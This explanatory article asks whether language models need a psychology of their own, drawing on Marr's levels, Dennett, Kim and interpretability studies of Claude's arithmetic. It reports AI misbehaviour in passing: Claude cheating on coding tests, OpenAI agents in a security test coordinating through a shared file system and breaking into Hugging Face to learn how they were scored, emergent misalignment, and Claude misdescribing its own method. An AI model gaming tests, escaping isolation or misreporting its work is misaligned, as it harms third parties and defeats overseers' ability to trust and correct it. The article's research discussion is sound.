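# Do Language Models Need a Psychology of Their Own?

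## What would a psychology of language models be?

A psychology of language models would be a theory explaining the behaviour of systems such as ChatGPT and Claude by states and dispositions of the whole system, including its beliefs, aims and character. Its advocates also want it to connect those states to the network that produces the behaviour. Researchers have pieces of such a theory but no agreed version, and they disagree about how much of it they could borrow from human psychology.

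Suppose a user asks a model for a program that passes a set of tests, and the model returns code that passes them without solving the underlying problem. One explanation points to an activation pattern, a particular configuration of activity inside the network. In April 2026, a team at Anthropic, which develops Claude, identified patterns in Claude that correspond to dozens of emotion concepts. *Il faut une science de « l'esprit » de l'IA* (Messéant, 2026) reports that the rate of cheating on coding tests rose from 5% to 70% as the pattern for desperation grew stronger. A second explanation describes a procedure in which the model picked out the outputs that the tests check for and wrote code that returns them directly. A third gives a motive, that the model was desperate to pass.

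These answers belong to different levels of description. A level is a vocabulary for explaining a system, with its own entities and regularities. The activation pattern belongs to the neural level, the procedure to the cognitive level and the motive to the psychological level. All three answers could be true of the same instance of cheating, but nobody yet has a general rule for getting from one level to another. The Anthropic result ties a pattern to a behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether "desperate" is the right word for the pattern, or whether the model is in any state that the word describes.

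### What a language model is

A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, converts each token into numbers and passes the numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many simple units, called artificial neurons. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, which normally stays fixed after training. The values the units take as the model processes a text are called activations, and they change with every input. The last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. The program then selects a token, adds it to the text and runs again.

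In pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a language model's weights to make it better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of human writing. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, in almost any voice. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, using example conversations and rewards for good answers, until the model reliably replies as one helpful character, the Assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as teaching a model to simulate many characters, and post-training as bringing out and refining one of them. Whether a psychology should describe that character or the network that produces it is a separate dispute.

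Developers call their language models black boxes even though they can read every weight. Trott's *In cautious defense of LLM-ology* (2023) explains why. Given the words "I like my coffee with cream and", a researcher can use the weights to compute exactly how active each unit becomes and how probable "sugar" is compared with "salt". But this calculation covers only one case, without giving a principle that covers a class of cases. An explanation has to compress, just as a map would be useless if it reproduced the territory atom by atom. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared this to gardening, where one can plant a tomato seed, water it and get a tomato plant without knowing how the plant works.

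The output alone does not explain the model's behavior either. In an experiment that Anthropic published in July 2026, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and to "introspect deeply" while counting. The model printed only the five numbers. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* reported that the researchers used a mathematical tool to translate the model's internal activity into words, and found "countdown" in the layers underneath, then "half way" at about the midpoint, and "done" after the last number.

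### How people explain people

People explain human behavior through an everyday practice and several sciences, and the proposals for explaining language models follow the same division.

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires and character. For example, we might say that someone took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and did not want to get wet. People do this without scientific training, and it works well most of the time.

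Scientific psychology tests such explanations by experiment and measurement. A well-known cautionary case is Clever Hans, a horse whose owner sincerely believed it could work out answers to questions. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* describes an investigation that found Hans was reading the questioner's face and posture. Such credulity helped behaviourism succeed. In 1913 John Watson urged psychologists to stop referring to consciousness and study only what they could observe and measure. By the 1950s behaviourism dominated academic psychology, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) recounts. Psychologists later returned to mental states, but now treated them as hypotheses that experiments could count against.

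Cognitive science developed around those hypotheses. Wulff (2025) describes its aim as unifying insights from philosophy, psychology, neuroscience, computer science and other disciplines to understand the mind. In practice, many researchers study what information a person represents and the steps by which the person uses it, without studying the brain tissue. Wulff also lists critics' complaints that the field has split into silos, relies on vague verbal theories, and has accumulated redundant constructs and measures, so it is an unfinished model for a science of machines.

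Neuroscience studies how neurons and the connections between them give rise to behaviour. In humans it works under severe limits. fMRI, a common kind of brain scan, measures changes in blood oxygen across a region, and Trott points out in *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?* that this resolution is far too coarse to show how individual neurons produce something like language comprehension.

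### The claim of a gap

The computer scientist Wilder argues most explicitly that models lack an equivalent of all this. Everyone starts with folk psychology, he writes, and layers of science, from experimental psychology down to neuroscience, then test which of its abstractions describe people well. This testing uncovers the mechanisms behind behaviour that common sense already described correctly, and it finds cases where something less obvious drives what people do. Folk psychology has survived these corrections and sometimes gained new concepts. For example, economists and psychologists who tried to make sense of apparently irrational choices arrived at satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough, and rational inattention, which means ignoring information that isn't worth the effort of processing.

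People also start from folk psychology when they reason about language models, but they are applying a folk psychology of humans to a new kind of thing. Researchers disagree about whether they should. Marks and colleagues recommend anthropomorphic reasoning on the basis of their account of the Assistant, since a model that has learned to play a human-like character may well behave like one. Miller, a psychology professor at the University of California, San Diego, warns against it in *If You Want to Understand AI, Get a Dog*, which the Hindustan Times carried in October 2026. He argues that humans bred dogs to be readable, which creates the illusion that dogs think as humans do, and that developers have shaped chatbots in a similar way. Chatbots also speak our language. In his view, a chatbot's apology is evidence of successful engineering, not evidence that the system feels sorry as a person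 would. Both positions seem reasonable, but folk psychology doesn't yet have a long record of success with models, as it does with humans, that could help us choose between them.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates this uncertainty. About 1,200 OpenAI agents (models that act on their own with software tools) were taking a security test, supposedly isolated from one another. They found a shared file system and used it as a message board, and some 700 of them went on to break into the AI company Hugging Face. In the account that Messéant relays, the agents had convinced themselves that a human grader would punish cheats, those that had already cheated thought they had nothing left to lose, and the agents broke in to look for clues about the scoring. Nautilus' *Can AI "Feel" Pain?* gives a simpler motive: the agents wanted the answer keys. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated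 and in August 2026 judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The motive matters for preventing a repeat, because better protection for the answer keys would do little to stop agents looking for the grading rules. All three accounts rely on beliefs and wants, however, and many readers would object that such systems cannot believe or fear anything.

The scientific half of the gap comes more from a lack of agreement than from a lack of effort. There are many studies of models, but they often borrow psychological terms without settling what the terms mean for a machine. *The Incomplete Bridge* (2025) gives the example of "attention", which means one thing in psychology and another in the design of language models. It also warns that designers who borrow theories of motivation may leave out the developmental history and lived experience on which the theories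 depend. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, find that researchers who study the insides of networks typically map internal patterns onto the categories of folk psychology. They consider the methods too fragile for the results people want from them. If they are right, some research on models uses everyday categories to label its findings, whereas psychology and neuroscience test those categories.

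The claim of a gap can be overstated. Researchers can record every activation in a model, rerun the same conversation with one word changed, and compare copies of the model saved at different points in training, none of which psychologists have ever been able to do with humans. But they lack a theory of which psychological terms to look for. Wilder adds that a negative result would also be useful. If belief and desire turn out not to be useful concepts for models, many intuitive strategies for dealing with models will fail, and some questions about "alignment", the effort to make AI systems act on the goals people intend, will turn out to be badly posed.

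### A short history of the proposal

The idea predates today's chatbots. In 2019 Rahwan and colleagues proposed a study of "machine behaviour" that would borrow from ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Around the same time, researchers published so many analyses of BERT, a 2018 language model with over 100 million weights, that the work acquired the half-joking name BERT-ology.

Trott extended the joke to "LLM-ology" in March 2023 (LLM stands for large language model) and divided it into two kinds. The behaviourist kind infers what a model can do from its responses to carefully chosen inputs, as cognitive psychology does with people. The internalist kind traces how information moves through the network, as neuroscience does with the brain. Trott thought the two were compatible and roughly parallel to the levels of analysis set out by the vision scientist David Marr. He also listed objections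 made at the time: that models go out of date within a few years, so findings about one may not hold for the next; that they are tools, like toaster ovens, rather than natural kinds, and so don't call for a science of their own; and that the work may be too hard. He replied to the toaster comparison that someone understands toasters, whereas the behaviour of language models surprised the people who built them. The objection about obsolescence is harder to dismiss, and any proposed psychology would have to find regularities that hold from one model to the next.

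The term "machine psychology" dates from the same year. In *Machine Psychology* (2024), a revised version of a paper first released in 2023, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues use it for behavioural experiments on language models that draw on psychology and related fields. They distinguish it from mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, and from benchmarks, which measure performance so that developers can compare and improve their models. Machine psychologists are less interested in the score than in using patterns of answers to infer the constructs and algorithms behind them, which would let them predict how a model will generalise and where it will fail.

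In *Studying The Alien Mind*, Feuillade--Montixi (2023) and a co-author who posts as NicholasKees proposed "LLM psychology" as a top-down partner to interpretability. The post treats models as alien minds. Drawing on animal research, it recommends open-ended observation alongside controlled experiments, and experiments suited to the kind of system under study. It was part of a series meant to draw attention to the approach, which did not claim to lay rigorous foundations. Readers objected early to the terms. Another page in the series, *Large Language Model Psychology*, defined the field as the study of how a model simulates characters. A commenter replied that this definition assumed a contested picture of models and left out ordinary questions, such as what a model's mistakes imply about the algorithm it uses. The *AI Psychology* page on the forum LessWrong has since defined the field more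 loosely, as an attempt to understand modern systems from the top down, in contrast to a bottom-up neuroscience.

In September 2026 Cameron Berg, founder of the non-profit Reciprocal Research, called in the *Wall Street Journal* for a science of the AI mind. He opened with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic on 9 September and had asked former colleagues whether they really wanted to train a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its "mind". In Messéant's summary, Berg argues that frontier models are like brains because both are distributed networks that learn representations and act on them, and that a network trained on the products of human minds will develop an artificial psychology whether or not anyone intended it. The likeness alone does not establish that conclusion, since networks of the same general type could differ in nearly everything a psychologist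 cares about. Berg is more careful about his experiments. He told Nautilus that his study of pain-like patterns in 25 models can establish which representations are active and how they affect behaviour, but does not resolve whether models have experiences. In October Miller returned to ethology, where Rahwan and colleagues had begun, and proposed asking about models the four questions that Niko Tinbergen asked about animals: what mechanism produces a behaviour, how it develops, what purpose it serves and how it compares with the behaviour of other kinds.

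### Studying people, studying models, and building a theory

Work under these names pursues different aims, and a result that serves one of them may do nothing for another.

Much of the psychological research on language models uses them to learn about humans. Text-only models are trained on a great deal of language but have never seen or touched anything, so they provide a baseline for how much can be learned from language alone. Trott and colleagues used GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, to test the idea that children learn to reason about other minds partly through exposure to words such as "know" and "believe". GPT-3 was somewhat sensitive to what a character in a story knew, but less so than people were on the same task. Taken as a finding about humans, this suggests that exposure to language could account for part of people's ability to reason about other minds, but perhaps not all of it.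 Trott acknowledges that the result could also be seen as a sign of a rudimentary form of this ability in GPT-3, or as a reason to distrust the task.

Other researchers use the methods of psychology to study the models themselves. Princeton's *Using Tools of Cognitive Science to Decipher Modern Artificial Intelligence* describes a visual search for a green letter L among distractors, some of which share its colour and some its shape. People search by checking the items one at a time, and when they are rushed, their accuracy falls steeply as the number of distractors grows. Models that process images show a similar fall. Researchers can use the human result to form hypotheses about the models. For example, a model may, like a rushed person, have no chance to check the items one at a time.

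Building a theory specific to models requires more than either, and it has hardly begun. Wilder's example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also changes traits that the training never targeted, as if the model had adopted the character of someone who would naturally behave that way. These traits cluster much as they do in people, but people don't switch between clusters the way the model does, so human psychology has no ready explanation. Wilder suggests one that can be stated mathematically, in which the model uses the rules of probability to infer its own "type" from cues in its training data and in the current conversation. Researchers could then test whether the switches occur when this explanation predicts they should, which would help show how literally to take the idea that a model is playing a role.

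## How do neural, cognitive and psychological descriptions relate?

Discussions of levels in language models usually start with David Marr's three levels, which Trott compared to the two kinds of LLM-ology. Marr's levels divide things differently from the neural, cognitive and psychological levels, although they look similar. Much of the disagreement about what counts as an explanation of a model comes from confusing the two schemes.

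### Marr's cash register

Marr (1982) used a supermarket cash register to introduce his levels. The computational level describes what the register does and why. It adds, and Marr explained why addition is the right operation by listing what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total shouldn't depend on the order of the goods, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Together these conditions define addition, however the numbers are written.

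The algorithmic level describes how the cash register computes the total. The register needs a representation, or system of symbols for numbers, and a procedure for manipulating those symbols. The number thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, while binary does the reverse. The same representation usually allows several procedures. Cash registers typically add the rightmost digits first and carry a 1 when the sum exceeds 9.

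The implementation level concerns the physical device. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm as the wires and transistors of a cash register. Marr also mentioned a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, that played tic-tac-toe by a standard unbeatable method.

Marr thought the three levels constrained one another only loosely, so some phenomena call for explanation at just one or two of them. The afterimage someone sees after staring at a light bulb is explained mainly by the physical mechanisms of vision. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. A brain circuit with two stable states presumably plays a part in this, but few people would accept an explanation that left out the two possible readings of the drawing.

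### Three questions or three kinds of thing

Marr asked three questions about one capacity. The division into neural, cognitive and psychological levels instead sorts the things an explanation mentions, such as activations, procedures and desires. Marr's algorithmic level nearly matches the cognitive level, since both deal with representations and procedures, but his computational level differs from the psychological level. A cash register has a computational level, because there is something it computes and a reason for computing it, but it has no psychology, so we can't tell whether a system has desires just from knowing what it computes.

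At the lowest of Marr's levels, the comparison depends on what counts as a language model's "implementation", which researchers define differently. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models*, pair computational modelling with the top level, cognitive psychology with the middle and neuroscience with the bottom. They count a network's weights, units and circuits as its implementation. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, finds Marr's scheme useful but calls it a "leaky abstraction", because any border between the levels has to be argued for. An abridged online version puts computer chips at the implementation level and circuits at the algorithmic one. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, start from logic gates, the simplest switching elements of a chip, and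 treat the matrix multiplications of the transformer, the network design behind current language models, as the algorithm.

| Marr's level | Ku and colleagues | Angelou | Keller and Eisenmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | The training objective and the ideal solution to it | The model's goal, such as following instructions | The learning objective |
| Algorithmic | Representations and processes inferred from behaviour | Training algorithms and the trained model, including its circuits | Matrix multiplications |
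| Implementation | Weights, units and circuits | Chips and memory | Logic gates |

Keller and Eisenmann point out an odd consequence of their version. Engineers seem to understand the model at all three levels, because they know the gates, the multiplications and the training objective, yet they can't predict much of what it does. The matrix multiplications are the same for every task. Explaining how a model adds requires knowing the particular procedure that training produced, which isn't in the general instructions for running a transformer.

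An earlier version of Marr's scheme clears up part of the disagreement. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) listed four levels, separating the mechanisms that carry out an algorithm from the hardware that implements them. In a language model, the circuits would be mechanisms and the chips would be hardware. This seems right, because the same weights can run on different makes of chip with almost the same results. The chips occasionally matter, though, because computers round off numbers such as one third, as Angelou notes, and the errors can build up over many calculations.

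Weights and activations both belong to the neural level, but weights explain why a model can add at all, while activations explain how it produced a particular answer. Features are harder to place because an algorithm finds them as patterns of activity, but researchers label them by looking at the texts in which they are active. A label such as "a number ending in 6" describes what the pattern represents, which is a cognitive description. An explanation that uses labelled features therefore moves from the neural to the cognitive level, and that move is justified only if the labels are accurate.

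### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The best-known example of such an explanation concerns addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute network that approximately reproduces Haiku's activity with 30 million features. Most of these features are inactive at any moment, and many are easier to label than neurons. Tracing which features influenced which others on a given prompt gave the researchers hypotheses about Haiku, which they tested by suppressing or swapping features in Haiku itself.

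They gave the model the sum 36 + 59. To learn what each feature responded to, they also recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers between 0 and 99. They found two paths working in parallel:

- A rough path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers of about the right size feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and this feeds a feature for a sum near 92.
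- An exact path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature for that combination, which works like an entry in a memorised table and feeds a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The estimate and the last digit then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. No step in this account carries a 1. Carrying is unnecessary because the rough path already puts the total in the nineties.

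The researchers then asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer 95 in this conversation too, and found the same features as before. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arose because the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas the circuits that do the adding developed because they helped it produce the right number.

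We now have several true or partly true descriptions of the same sum, and they support different predictions. At the psychological level, Claude knows how to add, is trying to be helpful and perhaps believes that it carried the 1. Someone who thinks of it this way would expect it to answer in one word if asked to, and to explain itself much as a person would. The second expectation is correct, and nobody could have derived it from the addition circuit. From Marr's computational description, we can predict that 59 + 36 will also come to 95, but we could predict this equally well for a cash register.

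The cognitive description is most useful for predicting mistakes. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. A child who forgets to carry will say that 36 and 59 make 85, and will make this mistake only in sums that need a carry. A system that combines an estimate with a last digit should go wrong when the estimate falls about halfway between two numbers ending in that digit. Its answer could then be ten too high as easily as ten too low, even in a sum with nothing to carry. The prediction is the same for any network that uses this procedure.

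The neural description supports stranger predictions, because the feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no sums. In a list of academic references, the model uses it to predict the final 5 of 1995, the year of volume 36 of *Polymer*, a journal that began around 1960. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45. Someone who knew only the procedure would have no reason to expect that interfering with arithmetic would change a date in a bibliography, since the network could have kept a separate copy of the addition table for each purpose.

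The addition example makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successes. The substitute network is an imperfect copy of the model, so the account may miss other mechanisms that contribute to the sum. Addition also has a known right answer and a mathematical theory, and we have neither for a model's motives.

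### Stances, persons and parts

Daniel Dennett's "Intentional Systems" (1971) describes three levels at which a person can predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, they work out the move from the state of the circuits and the laws of physics. From the design stance, they rely on what the designers built the program to do and assume that it will work. From the intentional stance, they treat the computer as a player that knows the rules and wants to win, and ask what the rational move would be. Dennett thought the best chess computers were already too complicated for anyone to predict in practice from the physical or design stance, so a human opponent did best to treat them as rational players. But if the machine starts making bizarre moves, it makes sense to predict its behavior from its design or wiring instead.

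This explains why it can be reasonable to talk about what Claude wants before anyone has found a want in the network, but it doesn't explain how the want is related to the network. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if and only if the intentional stance works well enough on it, but even they need some account of what inside the system makes the stance work. The design stance also needs adjusting for language models, because nobody designed Haiku's two paths. Lindsey and colleagues compare training to evolution, which produces intricate organisms by a simple principle. A researcher who wants to take the design stance towards a trained network must first find out what the design is, as a biologist would.

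In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Dennett distinguished explanations of a person from explanations of the person's parts. For example, someone pulls her hand off a hot stove because it hurts. She can't tell us how the hurting moved her arm, so to explain that we have to describe nerves and muscles. But the nerves don't hurt, and saying they do mixes two vocabularies that each work well enough separately.

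The same mistake is easy to make with models. The feature for 6 and 9 doesn't know any arithmetic, and if anything here believes that it carried the 1, it is Claude as a whole. The distinction also helps in judging Claude's false report. Anthropic has pointed out that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work, so we shouldn't hold it against Claude that it didn't mention its features. But carrying a 1 is something a person does rather than a detail of how her brain works, so Claude was wrong about something that a person adding on paper could usually report correctly. A closer human comparison might be someone who sees at a glance that the total is 95 and, when asked, describes the method she learned at school.

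### Same function, different machinery

A child, a cash register and Claude 3.5 Haiku can all add. Philosophers call it multiple realisation when physically different systems have the same higher-level property. Hilary Putnam used this idea in 1967 to argue against the theory that pain is identical to a particular kind of brain state. If that theory were true, all creatures in pain would have to share some physical state, but an octopus can presumably feel pain, and its brain is very unlike a mammal's. Putnam thought it more plausible that pain is a functional state, defined by its causes and effects.

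Jerry Fodor argued in "Special Sciences" (1974) that economics needs its own categories, and he thought the same of psychology. His example was Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. People exchange money by handing over coins or strings of shells, or by signing cheques. Each exchange is a physical event, but the exchanges have no physical description in common that a physicist could use to state the law.

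Even networks of the same general kind can have the same ability but use different procedures. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a single-layer transformer to add whole numbers. The model divided the task into parallel streams, one for each digit, and used different algorithms for different digit positions, whereas Haiku combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit. The description "it adds" fits both models, but a description of how one model adds may not fit the other, so researchers can't assume that a cognitive description of one model will apply to all models. Multiple realisation also gives only limited support to the idea of machine minds. If Putnam is right, being made of silicon doesn't prevent a system from having beliefs, but whether any language model has the organisation that beliefs require is still an open question.

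Carl Craver connects levels more tightly. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), he describes levels of mechanism, in which the things at each level are working parts of something at the level above. When a mouse finds its way through a maze, for example, a region of its brain called the hippocampus forms a map of the maze, neurons in the hippocampus strengthen their connections, and receptor molecules in those neurons open and close. To show that something is a working part, a researcher interferes with it and sees whether the behaviour of the whole changes, then sets the whole to work and sees whether the part changes. Haiku's features pass both tests, at least for addition. Swapping them changes the number the model writes, and giving the model a sum activates them.

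Craver's levels differ from Marr's because an algorithm isn't part of the computation it performs in the way that a neuron is part of the brain. Van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, combines the two by treating Marr's computational level as the thing to be explained. The explanation is a mechanism, which must be described by both an algorithm and the physical parts that carry it out. In van Bree's view, even a proven causal link between a brain region and a mental ability doesn't explain the ability until someone can say how the parts interact to produce it. By this standard, the finding that Claude cheats more as its desperation pattern grows stronger is a good start, but a mechanism would also include the steps between the pattern and the dishonest code.

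### Can a cognitive explanation stand on its own?

Craver and Gualtiero Piccinini have argued that psychological explanations are sketches of mechanisms, with gaps that neuroscience will fill. Daniel Weiskopf disagrees. In *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, he distinguishes two kinds of autonomy that psychology could have. It has taxonomic autonomy if it may divide the mind into its own categories, even where these don't correspond neatly to anything in the brain. It has explanatory autonomy if a cognitive model can explain something adequately without help from neuroscience.

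Weiskopf's main example is Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, the ability to keep information in mind for a short time. Baddeley drew it as a diagram of boxes, including one store for speech sounds and another for images. The arrows show which box affects which, but the positions of the boxes have no meaning. In a mechanism such as a synapse, the junction between two neurons, the shape and position of the parts are essential to how it works. Weiskopf concludes that Baddeley's model describes causes without describing a mechanism. Adding detail about what each store holds and how it holds it could make the model more accurate, and the model would still be psychology. Similarly, he argues that the psychological distinction between beliefs and desires would be the same whether a system kept them in separate stores or in one store with a tag on each to say which is which.

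Piccinini replied in the comments on Weiskopf's online post, *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, that mechanistic models leave things out all the time, so leaving out location only makes a model sketchier. Another commenter argued that if a box in a model turned out to correspond to nothing in the brain, this would undermine any explanation using it. Weiskopf answered that it is unfair to call a model incomplete for lacking information it was never meant to include. He also suspected that if the parts of a mechanism can be scattered in any way at all, we learn very little from calling something a mechanism. A third objection, which seems the most awkward for Weiskopf, is that researchers rarely know in advance which facts will matter, and if modellers can simply declare what their model is meant to explain, they can protect it from any competitor.

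Haiku's addition bears on this dispute. Suppose a psychologist had proposed the schoolbook method as a cognitive model of how Haiku adds. The method gives the right totals and matches Haiku's own description of how it adds. Only evidence from inside the network showed that the proposal was wrong. Weiskopf can accept this, because he allows any kind of evidence, including neural evidence, to count for or against a cognitive model. But he denies that the correct model, once found, needs the neural details in order to explain. The two-path account seems to support him, since it explains the answer 95 without mentioning any weights. That account would have been very hard to find from behaviour alone, though.

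### What is left for the higher level to do?

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* uses Marr's levels to argue that a description of a model's mechanism doesn't automatically make other descriptions redundant. People who dismiss talk of a model's beliefs because the model is only multiplying matrices are therefore often too quick. Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument, set out in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), is harder to answer. Kim grants that a mental and a physical description may both be true and asks which of them names the cause.

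Suppose that Claude writes a 5 because it knows that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. This knowledge depends on some pattern of activations, and that pattern, given the weights, is enough to produce the 5. So unless the 5 has two separate causes that are each sufficient, like a death from two bullets that strike at once, the knowledge either is the pattern or has no effect. Kim made this argument about people, but his premise that the physical causes are sufficient is unusually easy to accept for a language model, because a researcher can calculate each activation from the ones before it.

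One objection is that the argument proves too much. If activations leave knowledge with no causal role, then transistors should leave activations with none, and particles should leave transistors with none. Kim replied that a whole can have causal powers that its parts lack. A ten-kilogram table, for example, can do things that none of its pieces can. This reply may preserve a causal role for activation patterns, but it doesn't obviously preserve one for knowledge, because the knowledge and the pattern belong to the same network at the same time.

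Interventionists reply with an account of causation like James Woodward's in *Making Things Happen* (2003), where one thing causes another if changing the first, in the right conditions, would change the second. In Stephen Yablo's 1992 example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. It would have pecked at a crimson one too, so the triangle's redness made the difference, not the exact shade. Similarly, many slightly different activation patterns could represent the sum of 6 and 9, and what matters to the final digit is which sum the pattern represents. Replacing one of these patterns with another should leave the final digit alone, while replacing it with a pattern for 9 and 9 turns the 5 into an 8.

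Michael Baumgartner found a problem with this reply. Woodward's original test requires changing one possible cause while holding the others fixed, but nobody can change what a pattern represents while keeping the pattern and the rest of the network the same. Woodward later revised the test to remove this requirement. A defender of Kim can complain that the revised test addresses a different question, because Kim wanted to know what produces an effect, and something can make a difference to an effect without producing it. The complaint has some force as metaphysics, but someone who wants to explain or change what a model does needs to know what makes a difference, and the interventionist account is enough for that.

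Each state still needs its own evidence. The swap from 1995 to 1998 supports a causal role for a cognitive state, the representation of a particular sum. To make the same case for Claude's supposed belief that it carried the 1, researchers would need to change the belief and predict what else should change. If Claude no longer held the belief, it should stop claiming that it carried the 1, and it should also answer differently when a user asks which digit it carried or whether it estimated the total. Causal abstraction is an attempt to make this kind of test exact by comparing interventions on a simple model with interventions on the network.

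## Would studying circuits alone, or behaviour alone, be enough?

The interventionist reply to Kim shows how psychological states could cause what a model does, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to mention them. A researcher might learn everything she wants to know from a model's circuits, or from its behaviour, or from the record of its training, and then she wouldn't need a separate psychology.

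### The case for circuits alone

Psychologists inferred memory stores and motives from behaviour partly because they couldn't look inside the mind, and neuroscientists still don't have complete access to the brain. With a language model, researchers can read and change any activation. They can also start each experiment from a fresh copy, so one experiment doesn't affect the next. Friedman and Duede quote the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, who concede that there is far less behavioural evidence about models than about people, but add that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs".

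Goldstein and Levinstein wanted to use this access to look for beliefs and desires. A reductionist would go further and drop beliefs and desires altogether. Around 1990, Paul Churchland and others made a similar proposal about people. In Tsvetkov's summary, they argued that if the mind is a neural network, concepts such as belief probably don't correspond neatly to its states, so neuroscientific or computational explanations should replace them. The reductionist's claim is about a finished science, and it doesn't require that anyone can do this for Claude today. In that science, "it was desperate to pass" would add as little to an explanation as "nature abhors a vacuum" did once physicists understood air pressure.

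"Circuits" can mean the bare weights and activations. Perfect access to these allows perfect prediction, but only by running the model on each case. The word can also mean circuits whose parts have labels, such as "a sum ending in 5", but a reductionist who uses those labels is already using concepts from the cognitive level. Whether studying circuits alone is enough therefore depends largely on whether someone with complete access could find the right labels by examining only the model's internals.

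### A processor with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried this on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understand completely. The Apple I used this chip, and an early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors (tiny switches) and all their connections, accurately enough to run the original games in simulation. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, treated the games as the chip's behaviours, and applied the standard methods of neuroscience.

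First they studied the effects of damaging the chip, as neuroscientists study the effects of brain injuries. They jammed each transistor in the "on" position in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game from doing so, and jamming any one of about as many others made no difference. Another 186 transistors were necessary for exactly one game. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, and none of them specialises in a game, but a careless researcher could have concluded from these results that one was specific to *Donkey Kong*.

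They also looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, much as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to a particular stimulus. A few matched strongly, but none of the five examples they give has a direct role in setting brightness. When they averaged the activity over regions of the chip, they found rhythms that looked like brain waves but were by-products of the computation. They used a statistical test to infer which regions influence which, and it identified some connections correctly but missed others. When they compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Those signals are real, but knowing about them explains little about how the chip works.

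None of these methods uncovered what a computer science student learns about a processor, which is that it repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, with a separate unit for arithmetic.

Jonas and Kording's chip study is a limited guide to language models. They could only run whole games, and they thought they would have learned far more from the damage experiments if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip was running. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests that testing the chip module by module and combining the results with the wiring might recover a description that would satisfy an engineer. Researchers who study models can already control what the network is working on. In the Haiku study, they gave the model sums and swapped single features, a much more delicate intervention than jamming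 a switch.

But a researcher who gives a model only sums must already think of what it does as adding. Similarly, Jonas and Kording say of their own failure that they could have searched for adders if they had known the processor contained them. A researcher also has to decide what counts as a part. The Stanford article notes that nobody knows whether the brain divides into modules as the chip does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) raises the same difficulty for language models, whose individual neurons often have no single function that a researcher could name.

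### Feathers and electric fish

Marr wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand a bird's flight by studying only feathers. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) develops the comparison. Someone who began with an ostrich feather would be unlikely to discover that flight exists. It makes more sense to notice first that birds fly, then that they do it by flapping their wings, and only then to ask what the feathers contribute. The connection between feathers and flight is also loose, since bats fly without feathers.

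The same paper's example of electric fish shows that researchers can start from behaviour and still study too little of it. These fish generate a weak electric field and find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in it. When two fish with the same frequency meet, they change frequency to avoid jamming each other. Researchers could reliably trigger this response in a tank by playing a fish's signal back to it at a slightly different frequency. Walter Heiligenberg then traced the circuit behind the response from the senses to the muscles, which was perhaps the most complete account anyone had of such a circuit in a vertebrate.

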